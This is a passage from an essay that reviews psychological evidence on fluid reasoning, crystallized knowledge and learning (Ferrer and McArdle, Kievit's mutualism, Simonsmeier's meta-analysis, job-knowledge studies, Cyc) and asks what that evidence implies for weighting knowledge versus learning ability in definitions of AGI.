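The most influential test is Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle's *An Experimental Analysis of Dynamic Hypotheses About Cognitive Abilities and Achievement* (2004). They fitted change equations of this kind to repeated test results from 672 people, covering childhood to early adulthood. If Cattell was right, fluid ability at one time should have predicted later changes in crystallized ability.

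Ferrer and McArdle found no coupling between fluid and crystallized ability. They asked whether people invest fluid ability in crystallized abilities and concluded that "the answer seems to be negative", a passage that Sarraf and colleagues quote.

Their second set of findings was more favourable to Cattell. Earlier fluid ability did predict later gains in academic achievement, including quantitative skills. The theory therefore succeeds in part if crystallized ability means everything that people learn through schooling, but fails if it means mainly vocabulary and general information.

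The second reading is at least as relevant to AGI scores, because the ten-ability framework includes mathematics as well as general knowledge. Ferrer and McArdle's results therefore support the idea that reasoning helps produce some of what the framework counts as knowledge, but not that it produces all of it.

The study does not establish the reason for this difference, but a plausible one is that learning mathematics takes more reasoning than learning vocabulary. School mathematics keeps presenting pupils with new relations, such as the one between a fraction and its inverse, while people pick up much of their vocabulary by hearing words repeatedly. If so, the effect of reasoning would vary with how hard a subject is to work out, and a single coefficient for all knowledge would hide this variation.

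The sample also had few people at each age across a wide age range. The relation between the two abilities could be strong at seven and absent at twenty, and an average over both would be hard to interpret. Even so, the study is a real problem for the strong form of the theory, because if crystallized ability were only invested fluid ability, following 672 people over those years should have turned up some sign of it.

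### Groups with different chances to learn

Kvist and Gustafsson (2008), in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*, tested the theory without following anyone over time. They reasoned that if people use fluid ability in every kind of learning, then among people with similar opportunities, better reasoners should know more about everything. Fluid ability would then be what all the tests have in common, making it indistinguishable from general ability, or *g*. In a group of people with very different opportunities, fluid ability should match *g* less closely, because some people would know less for reasons unrelated to how well they reason.

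Kvist and Gustafsson studied such a mixture in Sweden, using results on 17 tests from 2,358 Swedes, 620 immigrants from elsewhere in Europe and 591 immigrants from outside Europe. They estimated four broad abilities and *g*, first for each group and then for everyone together. Within each group, the correlation between fluid ability and *g* was close to 1. In the combined sample it was 0.83, so there fluid ability accounted for about 69% (0.83 squared) of the differences in *g*. The rest has some other source, such as how long a person has lived with the Swedish language.

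The researchers had predicted this result, and their prediction was specific enough to have failed. But other accounts also fit. There may be a general ability that helps people with both puzzles and learning, and puzzles may happen to measure it best. Fluid ability would then match *g* within each group, even if nobody built knowledge by investing fluid ability. When the researchers combined the groups, newcomers' weaker Swedish could lower all their verbal results together, which would make the match worse.

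Results elsewhere are also inconsistent. Many researchers have found that fluid ability and *g* coincide, but John Carroll, whose work is one of the foundations of CHC theory, did not quite find this when he analysed American data in 2003. According to *Does Gf=g?* (2008), a commentary on a blog about intelligence testing, Kvist and Gustafsson suggest that the people in such samples may have had unequal chances to learn. This is possible, but it is an explanation after the fact, and confirming it would require measuring those people's opportunities to learn.

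Estimates of how close fluid ability is to the general factor, *g*, also depend partly on which other tests people take. Kvist and Gustafsson review evidence that verbal knowledge tests have the highest correlations with *g* when a set of tests contains several of them, but not when it contains only one.

### Later studies that followed people over time

*Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* comes closest to testing all of Cattell's theory, because it includes interest. The researchers tested 341 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 twice, a year apart. They also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys and seeks out hard thinking. They registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the analysis after seeing the results.

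Neither earlier fluid ability nor earlier need for cognition (enjoyment of thinking) significantly predicted gains in crystallized ability. The combination of the two did not significantly predict gains either, although this is the effect that the idea of investment most clearly implies, since a quick pupil who enjoys thinking should gain more than the two traits would separately suggest. Pupils who enjoyed thinking did gain more in fluid ability, and pupils with more fluid ability came to enjoy thinking more.

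The null result does not rule out a small effect. A sample of 341 gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation of 0.15, and a change model usually needs a larger sample to detect an effect of that size. One year is also a short time for vocabulary to grow. If most pupils gained about the same amount, fluid ability had little variation to explain.

*Stability and Change in Intelligence From Age 12 to Age 52* (2013), by Schalke, Brunner and colleagues, compared the test results of 344 people in Luxembourg at both ages. The investment theory suggests that knowledge should vary more from person to person as their lives diverge, while fluid ability should not. Differences between people did grow in knowledge and stay about the same in fluid reasoning. But they also grew in visual processing and speed, which psychologists usually group with the fluid abilities, so the widening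 was not specific to things people learn.

The abilities were also more closely related at 52 than at 12. As Schalke and colleagues set out the theory, diverging environments should weaken the link between fluid and crystallized ability. They discuss investment and a common cause acting on all the abilities as possible explanations of their results. Two measurements forty years apart cannot settle which is right, because they do not show what changed first. The study's tests of crystallized ability were also narrow. In one, people looked for spelling mistakes, and in the other they picked out words from jumbled letters.

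Other studies have had mixed results, which Rogier Kievit and colleagues review in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). As Cattell would expect, preschool children in one study who had better executive function (control over their own attention and actions) improved more in vocabulary over the school year, while vocabulary did not predict executive function. Other researchers found no effect, an effect in only one generation of participants, or only the reverse effect, with knowledge predicting reasoning. One group found effects in both directions and concluded that the investment theory could not explain them.

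A 2019 meta-analysis by Peng Peng and colleagues combined 680 studies with more than 370,000 participants. Fluid intelligence correlated at 0.38 with reading and 0.41 with mathematics, and more strongly with complex skills than with basic ones. In the studies that followed people over time, fluid intelligence predicted later reading and mathematics skills, and vice versa, even after accounting for people's starting levels. Peng and colleagues considered these findings only partly consistent with the investment theory. They thought other accounts fitted better, including one in which abilities help each other to grow.

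The stronger link with complex skills is consistent with Ferrer and McArdle's results on achievement. Reasoning seems to matter most for learning things that a person has to understand before using them, and may matter much less for learning facts such as the names of capital cities.

### Abilities that raise one another

The account in which abilities help each other to grow is called mutualism, a term from ecology for species that benefit one another. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed it in 2006. They wanted to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, without assuming a single general ability behind all the tests. Their growth equation for each ability is

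dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. The level of ability i is xᵢ, and aᵢ is how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the level it would reach without any help, which varies between people because of their genes and surroundings. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows down as the ability approaches its own limit. The second part adds the help from other abilities.

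Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute. Take two abilities, reasoning and vocabulary, each with a limit of 100 and each helping the other with a strength of 0.3. Both end up at about 143. If another person has a limit of 120 for reasoning and the same limit of 100 for vocabulary, her reasoning reaches about 165 and her vocabulary about 149. Her vocabulary is larger than the first person's, although nothing about her vocabulary was different at the start.

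The investment theory corresponds to a special case of this equation, in which reasoning helps vocabulary but vocabulary does not help reasoning. In this case, the first person reaches 100 for reasoning and 130 for vocabulary, and raising her limit for reasoning to 120 would raise her vocabulary to 136. Raising her limit for vocabulary would improve her reasoning under mutualism but not under the investment theory. The two theories therefore differ on δ, the effect of earlier knowledge on later gains in reasoning.

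Kievit and colleagues tested this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests again about a year and a half later. They compared models of change based on mutualism, the investment theory and a single general ability, and the mutualism model fitted best. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary.

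A follow-up, *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019), assessed 227 children, aged about six to eight, on three occasions. If abilities help each other develop, the effects should be larger when children are developing quickly. The table gives the standardized coupling parameters from both samples.

| Sample | Reasoning to vocabulary gains | Vocabulary to reasoning gains |
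|---|---|---|
| Adolescents and young adults | 0.155 | 0.203 |
| Younger children, second test | 0.218 | 0.329 |
| Younger children, third test | 0.276 | 0.449 |

The left-hand column shows the effect that Cattell predicted, which is positive but small in both samples. If vocabulary gains had a standard deviation of 4 points, an adolescent whose reasoning was one standard deviation higher would gain about 0.6 points more than a classmate with the same vocabulary.

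In every row, vocabulary has a larger effect on reasoning than reasoning has on vocabulary. Both effects were larger in the younger children than in the adolescents, but the difference was statistically significant only for the effect of vocabulary on reasoning. These results are some of the better evidence for investment in the weak sense, and they are also evidence that knowledge may contribute at least as much to reasoning as reasoning does to knowledge.

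Vocabulary may partly be a proxy for other influences on reasoning. A child with a large vocabulary often has parents who talk and read to her a lot, and they might improve her reasoning in other ways. Changes in the two abilities were also correlated beyond what the coupling explained, more strongly in the younger children (0.30, compared with 0.10), so an unmeasured influence may have been acting on both.

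The ability to learn new material easily is closer to long-term memory storage than to vocabulary or reasoning, and there is less evidence about it. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese primary school children three times on fluid intelligence and associative learning, which is the ability to form and reorganize connections between pieces of information. They used a model that separates changes within a child from lasting differences between children. They found that each ability predicted later improvement in the other and concluded that the two reinforce each other.

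*Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026), a comment on their study, disputes this with reanalyses of simulated data. In all of these studies, a lagged effect can appear in the statistical model because something else affected both abilities, or because the model fits their development poorly. Such explanations are hard to rule out with 160 children and three tests.

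An experiment could test whether fluid reasoning produces knowledge. Researchers would train fluid reasoning in a randomly chosen half of a group of children, give both halves the same lessons and see which half learned more. This would work only if the training improved fluid reasoning itself, rather than just teaching the children to do the puzzles on the reasoning test.

### The charge that the theory is weakly evidenced

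Sarraf and colleagues, writing in the journal *Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities*, say the evidence for the investment theory is weak. They discuss it because other psychologists use it to explain a puzzle. When researchers compare broad abilities, fluid ability is the closest to *g*, so tests of fluid ability should be the closest too. But when researchers compare single tests, vocabulary and general knowledge are often the closest.

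Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues (2011) offered a solution based on investment. If fluid ability is *g*, and people use it to learn words, then a vocabulary test sums up years of applied fluid ability. It would be a good indicator of *g* even though the words are learned. On this view, crystallized ability is a statistical summary of what people have learned and does not cause anything.

Sarraf and colleagues object that this solution relies on a theory with little direct support. Their main evidence is Ferrer and McArdle's study, which they consider perhaps the most thorough test of the theory so far. Kan and colleagues had already tried to answer it by suggesting that exposure to information through education, as well as fluid ability, produces crystallized ability.

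Cattell would have agreed, since schooling was always part of his theory. But the suggestion does not fully explain Ferrer and McArdle's result. If some pupils got better teaching than others, regardless of how well they reasoned, the effect of fluid ability would be harder to detect, but it would still be there. For teaching to cancel it, weaker reasoners would have had to get more or better teaching. That may happen in schools that put extra effort into pupils who are behind, but we would need evidence that it happened in this sample.

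Sarraf and colleagues explain the puzzle differently. Any one reasoning test captures only part of fluid ability, because its questions can't combine many demands without becoming too hard for most people. A broad vocabulary test is a simple way to measure how well a person acquires and keeps knowledge in general. Vocabulary tests could then be the best single indicators of *g* even if people do not acquire vocabulary by investing fluid ability. If so, the high correlation between vocabulary and *g* is not evidence for the investment theory.

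They propose two general factors, one associated mainly with fluid ability and the other mainly with crystallized ability. They support this with an analysis of how closely the tests of each kind connect to each other, and with genetic data from four large studies. They describe the second factor as weak. Their proposal offers a different explanation of the puzzle, but none of this evidence follows the growth of a person's knowledge, so it doesn't test whether investment happens.

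"Weakly evidenced" seems a fair description of the claim that knowledge is simply invested fluid ability, but it is too harsh for the weaker claim that fluid ability helps people learn. Kievit and colleagues found that effect in two samples, Peng and colleagues found it across many studies, and even Ferrer and McArdle found it for achievement at school. The idea that the influence runs in only one direction has little support.

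### From people to machines

Even if the weaker claim is true of people, it would not show that reasoning produces knowledge in a language model. The coupling parameters describe how children who differ in reasoning later differ in vocabulary. This relationship presumably arises from some process in the children, such as working out an unfamiliar word's meaning from the rest of the sentence. A language model gets most of its knowledge when training adjusts its parameters to predict text, and studies of schoolchildren cannot show whether reasoning helps with that.

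GPT-4 gives some reason for doubt, since it did well on general knowledge but scored zero for reasoning. The tests may have missed some reasoning ability, but GPT-4 still had a great deal of knowledge without the level of reasoning a person would normally need to learn so much.

One explanation is that people had already done the reasoning. When a chemist works out why a reaction happens and writes an explanation, a model trained on that explanation can reproduce it. The chemist's fluid ability then helped produce the model's knowledge. Applying the investment theory to machines requires showing that the model's own reasoning also contributed.

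After release, a model with frozen parameters and no other way to store information gains no lasting knowledge, however well it reasons. Typical schoolchildren, by contrast, keep much of what they learn, so researchers who study them can get sensible results without accounting for retention.

Comparing different models does not solve the problem either. If models that reason better also know more, that may be because their developers spent more on training, which improved both. A developer could test for investment by training two copies of a model on the same text, giving one extra practice in reasoning, and then teaching both the same new subject. If the copy with more practice learned the subject better and retained it, its reasoning would have helped to produce knowledge. The developer could also reverse the experiment by giving one copy more knowledge and testing whether its reasoning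 improved.

If the human theory is only partly right, reasoning can still deserve some extra weight for helping a learner acquire knowledge, particularly knowledge that takes understanding. But knowledge deserves extra weight on the same grounds. An evaluator who set the extra weight in proportion to the coupling parameters in Kievit and colleagues' samples would give more to vocabulary than to reasoning.

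The case for long-term memory storage does not depend on Cattell's theory. A system would need storage to build up knowledge from its own experience even if fluid ability and vocabulary were unrelated in people.

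## How knowledge supports learning and performance in people

Psychologists have good evidence that people who already know something about a subject usually understand and remember more of what they read about it. The evidence is much more mixed on whether knowledge also speeds up further learning, which would strengthen the case for giving it extra weight in definitions of AGI.

### What knowledge does

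Most people can keep only a few separate items in mind, but a person who knows a subject can group several items into one, which psychologists call a chunk. For example, someone who recognizes 1066 and 1945 as famous dates can remember the door code 10661945 as two items instead of eight.

Readers also use knowledge to fill gaps, because writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn (2020), in *Some context on context*, describe a classic experiment by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson, in which students heard a passage about balloons, a closed window and a string that might break. Every word was familiar, but the passage made little sense. Students who first saw a picture of the scene understood and remembered more than those who saw it only after hearing the passage or not at all. The effect of timing suggests that knowledge helps people while they are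 taking information in, not just when they try to recall it.

Experienced people can often recognize which method a problem calls for. An accountant who sees that two totals differ by a multiple of nine will look for swapped digits before checking every entry. People also remember a new fact more easily when it connects with one they already know. *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) adds that knowledge directs attention and helps people judge whether new information is plausible.

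Knowledge can also do harm, even when it is correct. Children who have practised with whole numbers may expect fractions to behave the same way, which can slow their learning. Experts can miss a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind first.

### Memory for chess positions

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tested whether strong players remember positions well because they have better memories or because they know chess. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt the position from memory.

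Chase and Simon tested chess players' memory for positions with 24 to 26 pieces from the middle of a real game. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A better general memory would have helped on both kinds of board, so it doesn't explain the master's advantage.

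Chase and Simon concluded that the chess master saw groups of related pieces, or chunks. If a person can hold about five chunks, and a master can remember 20 or more pieces, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. The master recognized four of nine further positions from a puzzle book, but he recalled those hardly better than the others (83% of the pieces compared with 79%), so he was not simply remembering particular games.

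One player at each level is a tiny sample, but the results agree well with earlier ones from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. The finding about random boards later needed a small correction. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Fernand Gobet and Simon found that experts keep a slight advantage even on random boards. This fits the chunk explanation quite well, because random boards contain a few familiar patterns by chance.

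De Groot had also found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. Much of what looks like superior reasoning in a chess master may therefore be recognition of patterns learned over years of practice. The experiment doesn't show how much reasoning the master needed to learn those patterns.

### Readers who know the topic

In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) compared knowledge of a topic with reading skill. They chose 64 of 624 pupils in grades 7 and 8 and divided them into four groups of 16, by whether they were good or poor readers and whether they knew much or little about baseball. The pupils read a 625-word account of half an inning, acted it out with wooden figures and retold it. The table gives the average number of ideas they retold, out of 197.

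| Group | Knew much about baseball | Knew little about baseball |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

Recht and Leslie found that poor readers who knew a lot about baseball retold far more of a passage about the game than good readers who didn't. Knowledge had a significant effect on every measure, while reading ability had no significant effect. They concluded that knowledge can compensate for poor reading.

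Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn call the study "fatally flawed". It left out pupils with very small vocabularies, to avoid problems with recognizing words. It also had too few pupils to detect a modest effect of reading skill, so the absence of a significant effect is not evidence that there was none. They go further and argue that the groups differed too little in reading skill for the study to show anything about its effect.

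That seems to overstate the case in the other direction. Good readers retold about 19 more ideas than poor readers with similar knowledge. A gap that large on the retelling task alone would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, by a rough calculation from the published averages and error terms. Recht and Leslie did not report separate tests for reading ability because their combined test of all eight measures fell short of significance. Reading skill probably mattered, but less than a third as much as knowing baseball (a gap of 19 ideas compared with 64). It might have mattered more if the examiner had not offered to help with unfamiliar words.

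A year later, Schneider, Körkel and Weinert (1989), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, asked a similar question about general aptitude. They gave a story about a football match first to 576 German children in grades 3, 5 and 7, and then to another 185. They separated "experts" from "novices" with a questionnaire on the rules and important events of football, and divided each group by performance on a test of verbal aptitude.

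In both studies, experts with low aptitude did better than novices with high aptitude on most measures. Among seventh-graders in the second study, experts recalled 19.0 of the story's 36 ideas if they had high aptitude and 19.8 if they had low aptitude, while the two groups of novices recalled 13.1 and 13.5. When Schneider and colleagues used the children's exact scores instead of dividing them into groups, knowledge usually explained more than 25% of the differences in performance, while aptitude typically explained between 1% and 3%.

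There were exceptions. Experts and novices did equally well when they only had to recognize sentences from the story, so the advantage of knowledge depended on the kind of test. In the first study, seventh-graders with high aptitude were better at noticing contradictions in the text. Schneider and colleagues also point to an earlier study in which children with higher aptitude did clearly better on a text about robots. That text was harder, and even the more able children probably knew little about the subject. Schneider and colleagues suggest that general ability matters more when a task is difficult and people know less about the subject.

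This qualification matters as much for an AGI score as the main result. The study tested children on a football story that was mostly easy and, for the experts, familiar. A framework that includes on-the-spot reasoning is meant to measure performance on material that is hard and unfamiliar. The aptitude test also measured vocabulary and verbal reasoning, which made it partly a test of crystallized ability, so the study did not compare knowledge with fluid reasoning alone.

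The researchers did not assign children to become football experts. Children who know a lot about football probably like it, and may listen more carefully to a story about it. All these experiments also measured what people understood or remembered from a short exposure, so they do not show that a person who knows more today will learn more over the next year.

### Whether knowledge speeds up learning

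The psychologist David Ausubel wrote in 1968 that what a learner already knows is the most important single influence on learning. Simonsmeier and colleagues tested this idea in a meta-analysis of 493 studies with more than 126,000 participants. People who knew more at the start of a study generally knew more at the end, with an average correlation of 0.53. But the average correlation between prior knowledge and how much people learned during the study was close to zero.

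The two results are compatible. Suppose three pupils start with scores of 20, 40 and 60 on a test. The table shows three ways they might learn.

| Points gained | Final scores | Correlation of first score with final score | Correlation of first score with gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 15, 25 | 25, 55, 85 | 1 | 1 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 35, 55, 75 | 1 | None, as the gains are equal |
| 25, 15, 5 | 45, 55, 65 | 1 | −1 |

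In every row, the pupil who knew most at the start still knows most at the end. Pupils who knew more learned faster only in the top row, and in the bottom row the others are catching up. The correlation between initial knowledge and final scores cannot distinguish between these cases, and would be perfect even if nobody had learned anything. Simonsmeier and colleagues say that many researchers, including themselves, had misinterpreted this correlation as evidence that knowledge helps learning.

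For gains in points, the relation between the two correlations is

r(gain) = (r × S₂ − S₁) / √(S₁² + S₂² − 2r × S₁ × S₂)

Here r is the correlation between first and final scores, and S₁ and S₂ are the standard deviations of those scores. If first and final scores are equally spread out, an r of 0.53 gives a correlation of −0.48 between first scores and gains. The final scores would have to be almost 1.9 times as spread out as the first scores for that correlation to reach zero. The correlation can therefore be negative even when knowledge does no harm.

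Part of the problem is that a pupil who starts with 90 out of 100 can gain only 10 points. To allow for this, researchers often divide each pupil's gain by the largest gain still possible. A pupil who goes from 0 to 50 and one who goes from 80 to 90 then have the same normalized gain of 50%. This measure has its own drawback, because it doesn't show that the first pupil gained five times as many points.

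The average correlation between prior knowledge and gains in points was −0.26. For normalized gains it was −0.06, not significantly different from zero. Errors in the first test could have lowered both figures, since a lucky guess raises a pupil's starting score and reduces the apparent gain. Simonsmeier and colleagues corrected for unreliable tests where they could and thought unreliability was unlikely to explain the result.

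Results varied widely around the averages. Simonsmeier and colleagues estimate that 95% of correlations between prior knowledge and normalized gains should fall in the range from −0.69 to 0.62. Most were fairly close to zero, with fewer at either extreme, so the average did not come from combining two groups of studies with opposite results. Prior knowledge was associated with larger gains when the teaching included written material (0.22), and its correlation with gains was relatively higher when the teaching was more demanding. Both patterns came from exploratory analyses.

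One possible explanation is that the benefits and harms of knowledge often cancel out. Another is that knowledge helps only up to a threshold. A child who doesn't understand whole numbers can't learn to add fractions, but once she understands whole numbers, being quicker at multiplication may not help her much. Teachers rarely give lessons on fractions to children who can't count, so most pupils in these studies may already have been above the threshold. Simonsmeier and colleagues found both explanations plausible but could not test them with their data.

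If the threshold explanation is right, knowledge is more like a minimum requirement than something that deserves a large weight. Knowledge would still make further learning possible, but more knowledge would not generally mean faster learning.

Randomized experiments could show more about cause and effect. In the meta-analysis, nine experiments gave some learners extra knowledge before the main lesson, and those learners knew more at the end (a correlation of 0.39). But none of these experiments could provide a correlation with gains. A pupil who has had an extra lesson may do better on the final test because she remembers that lesson, not because she learned more from the main one. *Retrieval-Based Learning and Prior Knowledge* uses a design that could help separate these two explanations. The researchers randomly assigned people to three days of training in one of two academic fields, then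 had everyone study new texts from both.

### Knowledge at work

*Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) combined four studies with a total of 1,474 people. The studies measured general mental ability, job experience, job knowledge and performance on a work sample, a test in which people carry out typical tasks from their job.

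Schmidt and colleagues used path analysis, a method that estimates how strongly each variable affects the next, assuming the researchers have the causal order right. Job knowledge had the strongest effect on work-sample performance. Ability and experience mattered largely because they increased job knowledge. When they held experience constant, the direct effect of ability on job knowledge became much larger. Among people who had spent the same time in a job, the more able ones had learned more.

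Hunter (1986), in *Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance*, reports a correlation of 0.80 between ability and job knowledge in civilian jobs, and the same correlation between job knowledge and performance. If ability affected performance only through knowledge, the correlation between ability and performance would be 0.64 (0.80 × 0.80).

When one thing affects another through something in between, researchers call it mediation. The total effect is the direct effect plus the product of the effects along the indirect path. Suppose, on a standardized scale, that ability has an effect of 0.6 on knowledge, knowledge has an effect of 0.6 on performance, and ability also has a direct effect of 0.1. The total effect of ability is

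0.1 + (0.6 × 0.6) = 0.46

Almost four-fifths of the effect of ability on job performance passes through knowledge. A supporter of accumulated competence can point out that once we know what an electrician knows about wiring, her score on a reasoning test adds little to our estimate of how well she works. A supporter of learning can reply that she knows so much about wiring partly because she learns well. Both are right, because ability improves performance mainly by helping people acquire knowledge.

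The ability to learn becomes more important when the job changes. If the building code is rewritten, two electricians who knew the old code equally well may differ in how quickly they master the new one, and a work sample from last year would not show that difference.

All of this assumes that ability leads to knowledge rather than the reverse. Learning to wire a house probably wouldn't raise someone's score on a puzzle test by much, but general ability tests often include vocabulary and arithmetic, which people learn. Some of the measured "ability" may therefore be older knowledge. The results also depend on how performance is measured. Schmidt and colleagues found that supervisors' ratings depended several times more on job knowledge than on work-sample performance, which agreed with Hunter's *A Causal Analysis of Cognitive Ability, Job Knowledge, Job Performance* (1983). Knowledgeable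 employees may impress their supervisors, so studies that rely on supervisors' ratings could exaggerate how much knowledge contributes to the work itself.

*The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* also gives some evidence that ability improves performance through knowledge. In this laboratory study, 200 undergraduates took tests of ability and job knowledge before running a simulated truck-dispatching office. Job knowledge predicted their performance better than ability did, and it accounted for the effect of ability.

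Evidence from hiring also links knowledge to performance. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from the personnel-testing research organization HumRRO, summarizes revised estimates in which job-knowledge tests have a correlation of 0.40 with job performance. Both job-knowledge tests and cognitive ability were among the five best predictors, but cognitive ability was the weakest of the five. An influential 1998 review had ranked it first. These estimates don't establish whether knowledge or cognitive ability matters more for someone new to a job, because employers can use job-knowledge tests only with applicants who have had a chance to learn the job.

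Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, find consistent evidence that ability predicts job performance even among people with long experience in the job. They consider studies of experts, such as chess players, harder to interpret because the samples are small and their members are often too similar.

Few of these studies separate fluid from crystallized ability, but a meta-analysis of more than 400 studies, covering about a century of research, did. Tests of crystallized ability predicted school and college grades, success in training, and job performance better than tests of fluid ability did. If knowledge helped only with familiar work, fluid ability should have predicted success in training better, because people in training have to learn something new.

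But a good predictor isn't necessarily a cause, and a large vocabulary partly reflects past learning. Tests of crystallized ability also overlap more with what schools teach and examine than tests of fluid ability do. A later meta-analysis of school achievement found that general ability explained about 54% of the differences between pupils, more than all the broad abilities combined. This suggests that comparing only fluid and crystallized ability leaves out much of what predicts achievement.

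### Ackerman's account of adult intellect

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman argues that intelligence tests don't measure most of what adults are good at. Many of these tests descend from ones designed for schoolchildren, who, unlike adults, have studied roughly the same things. A midwife, a tax lawyer and a sheep farmer may have similar vocabularies and solve puzzles equally well, but most of their intellectual ability lies in what they know about their own fields.

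Ackerman's 1996 theory has four parts: intelligence-as-process, personality, interests and intelligence-as-knowledge. Process includes reasoning and memory, and is close to fluid ability. Like Cattell, Ackerman thinks people invest it in learning. He gives more attention than Cattell to what they learn, which depends on their interests and personality. He thinks the resulting knowledge makes up a large part of adult intellect.

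In a study published in 2000, Ackerman tested 228 educated adults, aged 21 to 62, on their knowledge of 18 subjects. Middle-aged people knew more than younger ones about many of the subjects, although fluid ability usually declines over those years. Knowledge was also more closely related to crystallized ability than to fluid ability. He tested everyone at about the same time, so some of the difference between age groups may come from growing up in different decades. Still, it is hard to explain how older people do so well in demanding jobs unless knowledge plays a large role.

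Ackerman's theory makes it harder to use an adult as the standard for AGI. A test of general knowledge measures what most educated adults share, so it gives the midwife no credit for knowing how to handle a breech birth. A test covering every occupation would give her credit, but no adult could pass it. The theory supports counting specialized knowledge as part of intelligence, but it also shows that people become highly competent by learning a few subjects deeply. An evaluator who wants a system to match people in general might reasonably ask whether it could learn any of these occupations, as a young adult can.

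### The knowledge principle and Cyc

Some AI researchers reached a similar view by building programs. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, helped develop expert systems, which solved problems in one field by applying rules that human specialists had supplied. Some of these systems worked well with fairly simple methods of reasoning. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, published in full in 1991, Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat drew a general lesson they called the knowledge principle, which holds that a program performs at a high level mainly because of what it knows about its subject.

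They also applied the principle to learning. In the 1970s, Lenat had written a program called AM that started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and looked for interesting new ones. It arrived at numbers and then at prime numbers, but eventually it stopped making interesting discoveries. Lenat came to think that a program learns things close to what it already knows, so one that knows little has few starting points for learning more.

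Expert systems also failed abruptly on questions just outside their field, where a person would fall back on common sense or an analogy. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed giving a program a very broad base of everyday knowledge. People would have to write the first part by hand. Once the program had enough knowledge, it would learn mainly by reading, with people helping when it got stuck, and it would later make discoveries through its own experiments. They hoped the shift to reading would happen during the 1990s.

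Lenat had started the Cyc project in 1984 to build this base. Its staff wrote statements in formal logic, such as that a person can't be in two places at once, and built programs to draw conclusions from them. Over almost four decades, Cyc grew to tens of millions of statements. It showed that people can write down a large amount of common sense in a form that a machine can reason with, and that the machine can list the steps behind an answer. Some organizations paid to use it, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help medical researchers search patient data.

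Cyc never reached the point of learning mainly by reading. People continued to write much of its knowledge, and no public test showed the broad competence that Lenat had hoped for. In a 2003 contest called Project Halo, Cyc's developers and two other teams each had four months to prepare a system to answer questions based on about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Cyc's system received the lowest marks, despite its much larger store of general knowledge. However, a short contest in one subject was not a full test of the theory, and the graders also marked explanations, and Cyc's were too long.

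Without an estimate of the threshold, Cyc's supporters could answer any failure by arguing that the system had not yet reached it. Logic may also have been a poor way to represent what people know, much of which is hard to put into exact statements. Language models later acquired broad knowledge without anyone writing it out in logic, so Cyc's failure is weak evidence against the idea that broad competence requires a great deal of knowledge.

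Cyc is better evidence against the idea that enough stored knowledge will produce the ability to learn. It could keep every statement its staff entered, but it lacked a good way to acquire the next million without them.

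## Definitions that measure intelligence by the ability to learn new tasks

Lenat's team tried to make Cyc intelligent by adding to its knowledge. Some researchers think knowledge is the wrong thing to measure, and define intelligence by how well a system learns tasks it has not seen before. Their definitions base the whole score on the ability to learn, rather than just giving it more weight than knowledge.

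### Learning to do a task and already being able to do it

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by two features. The first is whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or only the important things people can do.

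OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition measures performance, so a system that outperforms accountants gets the same credit whether it learned accountancy last week or its developers trained it on little else. The ten-ability score of Hendrycks and colleagues also mostly measures performance, although a system has to take in new information to pass the storage tasks.

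In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Levels of AGI, a framework that grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. According to Aguilera Briones, they placed frontier language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and used "Competent AGI" for the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point out that the framework covers metacognitive tasks as well as cognitive ones. These include learning new skills, so a system has to learn in order to perform well. The framework therefore falls somewhere between definitions that measure learning and those that measure what a system can already do.

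Other researchers define intelligence by the ability to learn. Fletcher and Vu Khan cite Pei Wang, who defines it as the capacity to adapt to an environment while having too little knowledge and too few resources. The best-known definition of this kind is François Chollet's, which treats intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills.

The well-read system that retains nothing new could do well under the Charter's definition. The fast learner would fail that definition for years but might already do very well under one based on learning.

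### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

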